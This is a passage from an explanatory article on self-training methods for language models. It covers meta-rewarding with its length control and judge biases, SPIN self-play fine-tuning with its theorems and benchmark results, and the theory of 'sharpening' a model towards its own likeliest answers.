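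The meta-judge also tended to choose longer verdicts. The researchers discarded pairs whose chosen verdict exceeded a length limit, to keep the judge from becoming wordier.

### Choosing the shorter of two good answers

Wu and colleagues blame the judge's preference for long answers for the growth in length in the original experiment, and they changed the way the loop picks answer pairs. A setting called ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, determines how close two scores must be to count as equally good. If S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, then

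- the chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least (1 − ρ) · S_max + ρ · S_min
- the rejected answer is the longest one that scores at most (1 − ρ) · S_min + ρ · S_max

Take a top score of 4.8, a bottom score of 3.8 and a ρ of 0.4. The first threshold is 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 3.8 = 4.4, and the second is 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 4.2. Here are seven invented answers:

| Answer | Score | Characters | Scores only (ρ = 0) | With ρ = 0.4 |
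|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2,600 | chosen | |
| B | 4.6 | 2,100 | | |
| C | 4.4 | 1,500 | | chosen |
| D | 4.3 | 1,200 | | |
| E | 4.1 | 2,400 | | rejected |
| F | 4.0 | 1,700 | | |
| G | 3.8 | 1,300 | rejected | |

If the pair is chosen on scores alone, the preferred answer is twice as long as the rejected one, and over thousands of such pairs the model learns to write long answers. With the rule, the preferred answer is the shorter one, but the gap in score shrinks from 1.0 to 0.3. At this setting the gap could be as small as 0.2, and a noisy judge can easily rank two answers that close in the wrong order.

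The rule kept length in check. Over four rounds of meta-rewarding, the average answer on AlpacaEval went from 1,899 characters to 2,003. But the researchers had to adjust the rule as they went, setting ρ to 0, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.4 in the four rounds. The self-rewarding model that served as the comparison had the same rule but different settings, with ρ at 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. In the first round, both methods instead dropped pairs whose chosen answer was longer than 2,500 characters.

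### Better answers than self-rewarding alone

Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model, and the main difference between them is the judge's training. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard:

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
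| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| After the judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

A win rate of 39.4% was high for a model of this size in 2024. It was slightly above the 38.8% of SPPO, a similar iterative method whose reward model was trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data. Wu and colleagues also tried replacing their own judge with Starling-RM-34B, an outside reward model with 34 billion parameters. One round with it lowered the win rate to 24.6%. They suspect that this reward model, too, favored long answers.

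Much of the improvement did not need the meta-judge. After the initial fine-tuning, the self-rewarding loop added 10 points on AlpacaEval, and meta-rewarding added 14. The four-point difference is the case for training the judge, but the lead varied between rounds. Meta-rewarding led by 0.9 points after the first round, 2.3 after the second, 0.6 after the third and 4.0 after the fourth. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 39% has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, and the researchers report one series of models for each method. The different settings of ρ in the last round probably don't explain the final lead, because self-rewarding still reached only 35.8% when the researchers raised ρ to 0.3 in the fourth round.

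The evidence from Arena-Hard is weaker. Self-rewarding was ahead after the third round. After the fourth, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, at 26.8–31.2% for meta-rewarding and 25.3–29.5% for self-rewarding. The initial fine-tuning on judging examples also accounts for 3.6 of the 8.5 points the meta-rewarded model gained on this benchmark.

On MT-Bench, the meta-rewarded model's score for the first turn of a conversation rose from 8.32 to 8.74, while its score for the second turn fell from 7.91 to 7.84. Self-rewarding barely changed the first-turn score and lowered the second-turn score to 7.68. The AlpacaEval win rate rose in 17 of 18 subject categories, but mathematics was among those that improved only slightly, much as in the original experiment.

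Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, reran both methods on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, without the initial fine-tuning on human-filtered verdicts. The model's length-controlled win rate was 52.4% before training, 51.3% after self-rewarding and 54.7% after meta-rewarding. Meta-rewarding's 3.4-point lead over self-rewarding is close to what Wu and colleagues found, but its 2.3-point gain over the untrained model is far smaller than their 16.5 points. Ou and colleagues ran these methods for comparison with their own, so they had less reason to tune them carefully.

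Their own method, which also trains the judge by rewarding verdicts that agree with the overall ranking of the answers, reached a win rate of 59.9%. When the researchers removed that reward, the win rate dropped to 54.5%. This is good evidence that training the judge can help the actor, although the reward measures only whether verdicts are consistent.

### Did the judge get better?

Wu and colleagues tested the judge in three ways. In the first test, the untrained Llama model wrote two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 compared them in both orders. The researchers kept the 170 pairs on which GPT-4 did not change its mind, and checked how often each judge's scores put the same answer ahead. In the second test, each judge scored seven answers to a prompt and picked its own highest and lowest, and GPT-4 then compared those two. The third test used human rankings of 580 answers from Open Assistant.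 The table gives agreement after leaving out the pairs that the judge scored as ties:

| Stage | Fixed pairs, self-rewarding | Fixed pairs, meta-rewarding | Self-chosen pairs, self-rewarding | Self-chosen pairs, meta-rewarding | Human rankings, self-rewarding | Human rankings, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 56.5% | 56.5% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| After the judging examples | 51.8% | 51.8% | 73.5% | 73.5% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
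| Round 1 | 58.0% | 57.2% | 59.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| Round 2 | 53.4% | 56.6% | 60.0% | 72.3% | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| Round 3 | 55.9% | 61.2% | 72.7% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 65.2% |
| Round 4 | 53.1% | 59.5% | 78.4% | 79.3% | 62.2% | 64.8% |

On the fixed pairs, agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56.5% to 59.5% over the course of meta-rewarding. With 170 pairs, an agreement rate in this range has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so the rise is smaller than one standard error. Counting ties as half an agreement, the rise is from 55.95% to 57.44%, or two or three pairs. None of these judges is far above the 50% expected by chance. The self-rewarded judge ended at 53.1%, and the 6.4-point gap between the two methods could also be due to chance.

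The self-chosen pairs are closer to what the judge does in the loop, where it also has to find the best and worst of several answers. On these pairs, the meta-rewarded judge led the self-rewarded one by 9.2 points after the first round and 12.3 after the second. The lead then fell to 4.1 and finally to 0.9. Counting ties as half, the two judges finished at 64.50% and 64.44%.

The timing of the judge's improvement fits poorly with Wu and colleagues' argument. They trained the judge only in the first two rounds, then trained on answer pairs alone in the last two. Agreement on self-chosen pairs fell from 73.5% to 72.3% over the first two rounds, then rose to 79.3% over the last two. The self-rewarded judge, which never had any judge training, climbed from 60.0% to 78.4% over the last two rounds as well. This looks more like the side effect that Yuan and colleagues had expected. A weakness of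 the test is that each judge selects its own pairs, so a judge that happens to pick two very different answers has an easier comparison to make.

The judge's agreement with people rose from 64.2% for the untrained model to a peak of 68.3% after the second round, then fell to 64.8%. Wu and colleagues describe a "notable increase" in this correlation. In the first version of the paper, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), they added that the increase did not last, probably because the model's own answers had grown less like the human-written ones in the test. They also listed as a limitation that the judge had improved little at evaluating answers it had not written. The conference version omits both remarks, although it reports the same numbers.

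The initial judging examples had little effect on this measure either. They raised agreement with people by only 0.4 points here, compared with 13.6 points when Yuan and colleagues used them on Llama 2 70B. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been trained extensively, and Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it gently, with a learning rate one hundredth of the one they used for DPO.

### A judge that learned to be generous

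The clearest change in the judge was an unwanted, growing preference for higher scores. When two verdicts gave the same answer different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher-scoring verdict 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. By then, the reasoning in the verdicts hardly mattered, and a verdict that gave an answer 5 points would almost always beat one that gave it 4, whether or not the answer deserved the fifth point.

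DPO then trained the judge on this preference. In nearly every such pair, the chosen verdict was the more favorable one, so the judge learned to give high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers had successive judges score answers from the same untrained model. The mean score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds.

Inflation does harm because the scale stops at 5. If one answer deserves a 4 and another a 5, a judge that adds a point to everything gives both a 5, and the scores no longer show which is better. If the scale had no top, the same judge would produce the same pairs as one that added nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the bias sped up this saturation at 5. The judge also began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points. These partly offset the problem by leaving some room to separate good answers from very good ones.

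Position bias also grew. The verdict shown first won 43.9% of comparisons in the first round and 68.1% in the second. Among verdicts with equal scores, which could differ only in their reasoning, its share rose from 47.8% to 87.8%. Swapping the order cancels most of these wins, as in the blue sky example, and leaves largely the preference for high scores. The second round's judge training therefore probably taught the model little beyond that preference.

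Wu and colleagues write that position bias kept the judge from improving further in the third round, so they trained only the actor from then on. The published version of meta-rewarding trains both the actor and the judge for two rounds, then uses ordinary self-rewarding with length control for two more.

The argument for meta-rewarding suggests a reason for the failure. It objected that self-rewarding leaves the judge untrained and relies on it to work well anyway. Meta-rewarding does the same with the meta-judge, which changes whenever the shared weights change but is never trained for its task, and which was a worse guide after a single round.

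### Is comparing verdicts easier than giving them?

The method only makes sense if a model that gives unreliable verdicts can still recognise which of two verdicts is better. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption as the hypothesis that critiquing a critique is easier than writing the critique. This extends the familiar idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, reviewing a long mathematical proof is hard, but once a critic has pointed to the line that seems wrong, a second reader only has to examine that line.

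In a test of the idea, 32 people with university degrees worked through five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, people answering alone were right 66.3% of the time. Those who saw two earlier answers and criticised them before giving their own were right 82.5% of the time, and those who also saw two such critiques were right 90.6%. Accuracy rose in the same order on all five sets.

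Part of this increase comes from pooling more people's work, so Wen and colleagues also compared the critiques of critiques with a majority vote among ordinary critiques that took about the same total effort. The advantage was then between 0 and 4 points, and 4 points is fewer than three of the 64 questions. The hypothesis looks plausible for people, but the benefit is modest. When AI models criticised the critiques instead, the researchers found "notable limitations".

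Other tests on models are more favorable. *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025) reports that a panel of several models could accurately separate good verdicts from bad ones without human help, though the test covered only 350 verdicts. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* describes one of the first systematic studies of bias in meta-judges, which found that they were about as biased as single judges but had modestly less position bias.

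Meta-rewarding also gives the model a harder comparison than the one Wen and colleagues gave people. Their participants read critiques by different people, who might notice different things. A meta-judge reads two verdicts that the same model wrote about the same answer, and they differ only because the model samples its words at random. If one verdict mentions a real error that the other misses, the judge can learn from the comparison. But an answer that rests on one of the model's false beliefs, such as the leap-year rule described earlier, may get a 5 in all eleven verdicts, and comparing them won't expose the mistake. The loop will also usually skip such an answer, because it trains the judge on the answer whose scores vary most.

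## SPIN: the view that reference answers can replace a judge

Meta-rewarding addresses doubts about the judge by adding another layer of judging, whereas self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) uses no judge. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from prompts and reference answers that developers have already used for supervised fine-tuning. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, and training treats the reference answer as chosen and the model's answer as rejected. The label depends only on where an answer came from, so no judge has to compare the two.

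The researchers noticed that fine-tuned models still gave worse answers than the references they had learned from, and SPIN relies on this gap. They asked one such model how most commuters in Southampton travel. It replied that 55% drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures it had probably invented. The reference answer includes a disclaimer about having no current data and describes buses as historically the most popular option. More supervised fine-tuning would raise the probability of the reference answer, but would never expose the model to its own mistake. A SPIN pair contains those percentages in the rejected answer, so training pushes directly against them. The next model in the series described the city's transport without giving any percentages.

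### Two players, one model

Chen and colleagues describe each round as a game between two versions of the same model. The opponent, π_old, which is the model from the end of the previous round, writes an answer y′ to each prompt x. The main player, which is the model in training, must tell y′ apart from the reference answer y.

Let f(x, y) be a score that should be high for reference answers and low for the opponent's. The simplest goal would be to maximise the average of f(x, y) − f(x, y′). This difference has no upper limit, however, so training could drive the scores of the opponent's answers towards minus infinity. The researchers instead minimise the average of

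−log σ( f(x, y) − f(x, y′) )

which is the reward-model loss and flattens out once the difference is large.

The opponent then needs an update, so that its answers become harder to distinguish from the references. The best new opponent is the model π that maximises

average of f(x, y) over answers y drawn from π − λ · KL( π ‖ π_old )

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The positive number λ (lambda) sets the penalty for moving away from the old model. This is the reinforcement-learning goal behind DPO, with f as the reward and λ in place of β, and it has the same kind of solution:

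π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · exp( f(x, y) / λ )

The sign ∝ leaves out the division by Z(x), the total over all answers.

So far, the game seems to need a scoring function and a separate step to update the model. Chen and colleagues merge the two by restricting f to scores of the form

f(x, y) = λ log( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )

where π is the language model in training. If we put this into the solution above, λ and π_old cancel and π_new = π. The weights that best separate the references from the old answers are therefore also the weights of the best new opponent, and a single training step does both jobs. The loss on one pair is

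−log σ( λ log( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) − λ log( π(y′ | x) / π_old(y′ | x) ) )

This is the DPO loss, with the reference answer as chosen, the model's own answer as rejected, and the previous round's model as the frozen copy. The score f is the implicit reward, so it comes from the model's weights and needs no written verdict. After training, the new model becomes the opponent and writes fresh answers for the next round.

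Unlike ordinary DPO, SPIN needs only one good answer per prompt. Its derivation also works with decreasing, convex loss functions other than the logistic loss, but only the logistic loss gives the DPO formula.

### Where the updates lead

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about this process. Write π_data(y | x) for the probability that the reference answer to prompt x is y. Theorem 5.2 assumes that some setting of the model's weights reproduces π_data exactly. It has two parts:

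- If π_old = π_data, then keeping π = π_old minimises the average loss, for any λ ≥ 0.
- If π_old ≠ π_data, then there is a λ for which keeping π = π_old does not minimise the average loss.

A model that already answers exactly as the references do has nothing more to learn from SPIN. When both answers come from the same distribution, either could equally well have been the reference, so whatever the model gains by favouring one, it loses at least as much when the labels are swapped. Its lowest possible average loss is therefore log 2, or about 0.69, which it gets by not changing. A model that answers differently can still lower its loss if λ is small enough, because the proof shows that a model matching the references would then have a loss below 0.69.

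Theorem 5.4 gives the result of a full round with the logistic loss:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · ( π_data(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/λ)

Each update raises the probability of answers that are more common among the references than in the model's output and lowers the probability of those that are less common. The exponent 1/λ sets the size of the step. The theorem assumes that training finds the true minimum of the loss and that a language model can represent the result.

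Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The model gives A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, while the references contain A 40% of the time and B 60%. With λ = 2, the exponent is one half, so A gets 0.8 × √(0.4/0.8) = 0.566 and B gets 0.2 × √(0.6/0.2) = 0.346. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.62 and 0.38. Repeating the calculation gives the later rounds:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
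| Reference answers | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Model at the start | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After one round | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| After two rounds | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| After three rounds | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The value of λ determines whether the model's odds converge to the references' odds, and how quickly. At the start, the model's odds of A against B are 4 to 1, six times the references' odds of 2 to 3. Each round raises this factor to the power 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 2, the power is one half, so the factor shrinks from 6 to 2.4, then 1.6, and approaches 1. With λ = 1, the power is zero, and the model matches the references after one round. With λ below 1, the power is negative, and the model overshoots. If λ is below one half, each overshoot is larger than the last, and the odds never converge.

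The paper's appendix sets β to 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5.0 for the fourth, and this β appears to be the λ of the theorems. At 0.1, the formula would cut the probability of A from 0.8 to about one in 15 million in one round, then swing even further the other way in the next. Nothing like this happened in the experiments, presumably because training stopped long before it reached the minimum. Each round made only two passes over the data, at a very low learning rate. Theorem 5.4 therefore describes which way the real training moved the model much better than where the model ended up. Chen and colleagues take the theorem as further confirmation that the process converges to the references, but the formula supports this only when λ is above one half. They point out that a larger λ makes training more stable as the model nears the references, which fits their choice for the last round.

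### Four rounds on a small chat model

Chen and colleagues used zephyr-7b-sft-full, which Hugging Face had made by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on Ultrachat200k, a set of 200,000 conversations. They took 50,000 prompts and their reference answers from the same set. They call the reference answers human, although an OpenAI model wrote them. In each round from the second on, they combined the latest generated answers with those from the previous round, giving 100,000 training pairs.

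They measured progress mainly with six benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The table shows the average of the six scores, three of the individual scores, and then the MT-Bench score. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MMLU tests knowledge of academic and professional subjects. The paper numbers the rounds from 0 to 3.

| Model | Average of six | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
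|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | – |
| One more pass of supervised fine-tuning | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 | – |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs graded by GPT-4 | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | – |

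The average benchmark score rose by five points, with more than three-quarters of the gain coming from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. MMLU fell by about a point. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is the best evidence for the method. Another pass of fine-tuning on all of Ultrachat200k made the model slightly worse, while SPIN clearly improved it with a quarter of the same references. When the researchers kept training on the first round's pairs instead of generating new answers, the scores levelled off below those of the second round.

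SPIN overtook DPO in its second round without using GPT-4's verdicts. But it needed far more training, with 350,000 pairs over four rounds, and half of its final lead over DPO comes from GSM8K. When the researchers ran DPO on GPT-4's verdicts after the fourth round of SPIN, the average score rose another 0.89 points, to 64.05, and the TruthfulQA score rose by more than five points. The model apparently learned something useful from the verdicts that it had not learned from the references.

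The gains shrank each round, from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had reached a limit. But they cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value from the third round on, and in the fourth they raised β fifty-fold, which keeps the model much closer to the previous round's model. These changes would have reduced the last gains even if the model still had plenty to learn.

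### Longer runs and newer losses

A group at Nanjing University and Alibaba has since run SPIN for five rounds and proposed two replacements for its loss. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, score each answer separately instead of scoring the difference between two. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, add a third answer to each pair and call the method T-SPIN. Both papers use 50,000 references from Ultrachat200k and report an average over ten benchmarks. The two sets of benchmarks differ, so only rows from the same comparison in this table are comparable:

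| Comparison | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, first paper | SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| | SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Mistral-7B, second paper | SPIN | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| | T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |
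| Zephyr-7B, second paper | SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| | T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

In the newer runs on Zephyr, the model that Chen and colleagues used, SPIN's score peaked in the third round and then fell by half a point. SPIN barely improved Mistral-7B, but that is a base model, and Chen and colleagues designed SPIN for models that have already had supervised fine-tuning. The newer runs also trained on 50,000 generated answers per round without adding those from the previous round, so they may have been less stable than the original runs.

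The small dips may not mean much. Both papers report SPIN's GSM8K accuracy on Mistral-7B after the second round, and although the experiments look nearly the same, one figure is 32.9% and the other is 39.7%. If a repeat can differ by seven points on one benchmark, a half-point drop in a ten-benchmark average is weak evidence of instability. The newer methods' lead of about three to four points by the fifth round is harder to dismiss.

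Both papers explain the instability in the same way. If the model's answer is identical to the reference, the two terms inside the SPIN loss cancel, so the loss is 0.69 whatever the weights are and gives no training signal. This is correct for answers that match word for word, but long answers rarely do. If the model matches the references only in distribution, the symmetry argument behind Theorem 5.2 still applies, and moving away from that distribution raises the average loss. Noise is a more likely cause. With one reference and one generated answer per prompt, a model already close to the references can still lower its training loss by memorising accidental differences between two equally good answers.

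SPIN has another fault, for which the evidence is more direct. It can reward reference answers over generated ones without making the model more likely to write them. The SPACE experiments found that reference answers lost implicit reward during SPIN's first round, but the gap still widened because generated answers lost it faster. The DPO loss allows this, as in the last row of the wine-stain example. In the T-SPIN experiments, the reference answer had a higher reward than the generated answer but a lower probability in nearly half of the samples from SPIN's second round. This can happen because the reward measures how much more probable an answer has become since the last round, but the model writes according to how probable it is now.

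SPACE addresses the falling rewards. With r(y) = log( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) and one generated answer per reference, its loss is

−log σ( r(y) ) − log σ( −r(y′) )

The reference answer now has to gain probability and the generated answer has to lose it, separately. In the wine-stain example, the DPO loss was 0.12 both when the good answer doubled in probability and when it became less likely. The SPACE loss is 0.63 in the first case and 0.91 in the second. Wang and colleagues also prove that this loss is lowest when the model matches the reference distribution, and that a model that reaches this point stays there.

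T-SPIN keeps the comparison between answers but removes the old model from the formula. The third answer, y₀, comes from the model as it was before the first round:

−log σ( α log π(y | x) − α log π(y′ | x) ) − β log σ( α log π(y′ | x) − α log π(y₀ | x) )

By default, α is 1 and β is 0.1. The first term makes the reference more probable than the latest generated answer. The second makes the latest answer more probable than the original one, which provides a training signal even when the first comparison provides little. Since no old model appears in the loss, a higher score always means a higher probability.

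Without the second term, Zephyr's average still rose to 41.79 by the fifth round, compared with 43.47 for the full method and 40.62 for SPIN. The third answer therefore helps, but removing the old model seems to matter too. Almost nine-tenths of the full method's improvement came from GSM8K and IFEval, a test of explicit instructions such as "write in more than 400 words".

T-SPIN also outperformed supervised fine-tuning with fewer reference answers. After two rounds with 50,000 of them, it averaged 42.56, while supervised fine-tuning reached 40.65 with the same 50,000 and 42.01 with all 200,000. These results support the more modest claim that self-play gets more out of a fixed set of good answers than imitation alone.

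### When the model's answer is the better one

A fixed set of answers also limits how good the model can become. By the first part of Theorem 5.2, the model gains nothing more from training once it answers as the references do. Chen and colleagues concede that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance", and they suggest looking for targets that change over time. SPACE has the same ceiling, since its objective is minimized at the reference distribution. Self-rewarding has no such fixed target, but its judge can drift.

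SPIN can make a model worse well before the model reaches the ceiling, because SPIN assumes the reference is better than the model's answer for every prompt. Suppose A is correct and B is wrong in the example with two answers. The model starts out giving A 80% of the time, but only 40% of the references give A. Three rounds of SPIN bring the model down to 45%. The calculation is the same as before, because it doesn't depend on which answer is right.

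SPIN can train a model towards a false answer when the reference data is wrong. If the reference answer is that 1900 was a leap year and the model correctly answers that it wasn't, SPIN treats the correct answer as the rejected one. This happens even if the model would have chosen correctly as a judge, because SPIN doesn't use the model's judgment. Self-rewarding can also train a model towards a false answer, but there the error comes from the model's own judgment.

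Even when the two answers are equally good, training still favours the reference, and the remaining differences may be matters of style. An example that Chen and colleagues include to show improvement suggests how this can go wrong. The question was how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compared with that of nearby towns. The reference answer included a disclaimer about having no access to the latest data and recommended official statistics. After three rounds, the model had picked up the disclaimer but not the caution about figures. Its answer began by saying that it had no recent data, then cited a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC for a forecast of 2.3% a year, against 2.8% for the south-east of England.

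Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, argue that the reference answer may be no better than the model's, or partly worse, for a nontrivial share of prompts. The implicit reward can then overfit to these misleading pairs. They attribute this risk to SPIN's unbounded reward. An answer that never appears among the references has an ideal score of log 0, or minus infinity, so a few bad pairs can have a very large influence.

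Their remedy is to subtract a penalty on the squared reward, averaged equally over reference answers and the model's own. The best reward for an answer is then

r(x, y) = (1/c) · ( π_data(y | x) − π(y | x) ) / ( π_data(y | x) + π(y | x) )

where c sets the strength of the penalty. This always lies between −1/c and 1/c. With c = 1, the starting model in the two-answer example gives A a reward of −0.33 and B a reward of 0.5. The corresponding ideal scores in SPIN are −0.69 and 1.10. Li and colleagues report more stable training and consistent improvements over earlier self-play methods.

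The bound limits how much harm a bad pair can do, but A still gets the negative reward, even if it is correct. T-SPIN relies even more on where an answer came from, because it also assumes that the latest model's answer is at least as good as the original model's. A developer could remove the mislabelled pairs before training, but SPIN would then need a judge to compare each reference with the model's answer.

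## Sharpening: the view that self-judgment brings out what a model already knows

SPIN's reference answers bring outside information into every training pair. Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding have no such source once the loop starts, which invites an objection from information theory. The data-processing inequality states that processing data cannot add information about whatever the data came from. For example, editing a photo cannot recover a number plate that the camera failed to capture. Similarly, if one model writes both the answers and the verdicts, the training pairs contain no information about which answers are right beyond what was already in its weights.

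Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the objection but reply that a model may contain "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract. Take the question of which two prime numbers multiply to 8,633. The question already fixes the answer, so finding it takes work but no new information. Checking the answer, 89 and 97, takes one multiplication. A model that seldom writes "89 and 97" but reliably recognises it as correct can sample many answers, keep the one that passes the check and train on it. After training, it gives the right answer at the first attempt. But if the training data never mentioned the name of a neighbour's dog, the model cannot find the name by checking its guesses.

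### What it means to sharpen a model

Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model's probability towards the answers with the highest self-reward. The self-reward could be a written verdict. For their theorems they use something simpler, the log-probability of the whole answer under the model as it was before self-training, π_base:

r(y | x) = log π_base(y | x)

The answer with the highest reward, y*(x), is then the model's most probable answer. Sharpening can still help, because a model may give this answer rarely even though it gives it more often than any other. Greedy decoding, the usual shortcut for finding the most probable answer, picks the most probable token at every step and can miss it. Suppose a model starts its answer with "The" 60% of the time and with "Canberra" 40% of the time. After "The" it has many possible continuations, none with a probability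 above 0.3, so no answer that starts this way has a probability above 0.18. After "Canberra" it stops 90% of the time, which gives the one-word answer a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and therefore misses "Canberra", the most probable answer.

Even when the self-reward is just the probability a model assigns to an answer, scoring an answer is easier than finding the highest-scoring one. Scoring only requires multiplying the answer's token probabilities, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

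A trained model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

P[ π̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε

where P is the probability over randomly drawn prompts x. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the model gives the original model's favourite at least 90% of the time, on at least 95% of prompts. The most important threshold is one half. If an answer has a probability above 0.5, then each of its tokens must also have one above 0.5, because the answer's probability is their product. No rival token can beat them, and greedy decoding is certain to find the answer.

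### The cost of finding a rare favourite

A loop that learns from samples can only learn from answers that turn up in them. Huang and colleagues measure this difficulty with a coverage coefficient:

C_cov = average over prompts of 1 / π_base(y*(x) | x)

A prompt whose most likely answer has a probability of 0.5 contributes 2 to the average, and one whose most likely answer has a probability of 0.001 contributes 1,000. A few hard prompts can therefore dominate the coefficient. Long answers also make it very large, since a 100-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.9 comes up only about once in 38,000 samples. To reduce this problem, the researchers also prove versions of their results for a looser goal that accepts any answer nearly as likely as the top one.

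They count the cost of sharpening as m, the number of prompts times the number of answers sampled for each. The algorithm may draw answers from the original model and look up their probabilities, but may not inspect its weights. For some sets of models, every algorithm of this kind needs at least roughly

C · log|Π| / ( ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)) )

samples. C is an upper limit on the coverage coefficient, and |Π| is the number of models in the set. Doubling C nearly doubles the cost, and halving the share of prompts on which sharpening may fail nearly quadruples it.

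The first of the two algorithms they analyse, SFT-Sharpening, samples N answers to each prompt, keeps the most probable and fine-tunes the model on the answers it has kept. With N at around C_cov/ε, it needs on the order of

C_cov · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δ ε²)

samples, where ρ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a fixed δ this matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so in the worst case no algorithm that samples this way can do much better. A variant that adjusts the number of samples to the prompt reduces ε² to ε.

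RLHF-Sharpening instead maximises the self-reward with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. It takes its name from reinforcement learning from human feedback, although no human feedback enters. The formula behind DPO gives the ideal result:

π_β(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them makes the large ones larger and the small ones smaller. This method needs only two sampled answers per prompt, but it works poorly when the two most likely answers have similar probabilities. If these are 0.30 and 0.29, squaring them hardly separates them, and it takes a power of about 65 to make the first answer nine times as likely as the second. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the most likely answer is at least 1 + γ times as likely as any other, and the number of samples in their bound grows with 1/γ². SFT-Sharpening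 avoids this problem because it keeps the 0.30 answer whenever both are sampled.

RLHF-Sharpening can avoid the dependence on coverage by adding a bonus for exploring unfamiliar answers. Its bound then depends on how well the probabilities of some answers predict those of others. In a simple class of models, where an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of known features, sampling alone can require a number of draws that grows exponentially with the number of features, while exploration needs only a polynomial number. This proves that coverage is not always a barrier, but real language models are far more complicated, so the result gives little indication of how many draws a chatbot would need.

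### Are a model's likeliest answers its best ones?

These theorems concern how efficiently a model can learn to give the answers it scores highest. Experiments are needed to tell whether those answers are good. Huang and colleagues tested seven models, including four from Microsoft's Phi family and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and science. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and kept the one with the highest log-probability.

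The kept answer was right more often than a single random sample for every model on every task. The result against greedy decoding was much weaker. The kept answer was right more often for at least one model on each task, and on at least one task for each model. Correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

In some cases, more samples made the results worse. One cause was a weak model, such as Llama 3.2 3B, whose probabilities predicted correctness poorly. Another was a bias towards short answers. Every additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so GPT-3.5's most probable answers to school mathematics problems often skipped the working and got the result wrong. Written verdicts have the opposite bias, towards long answers. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length,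 or taking a majority vote, generally gave larger improvements.

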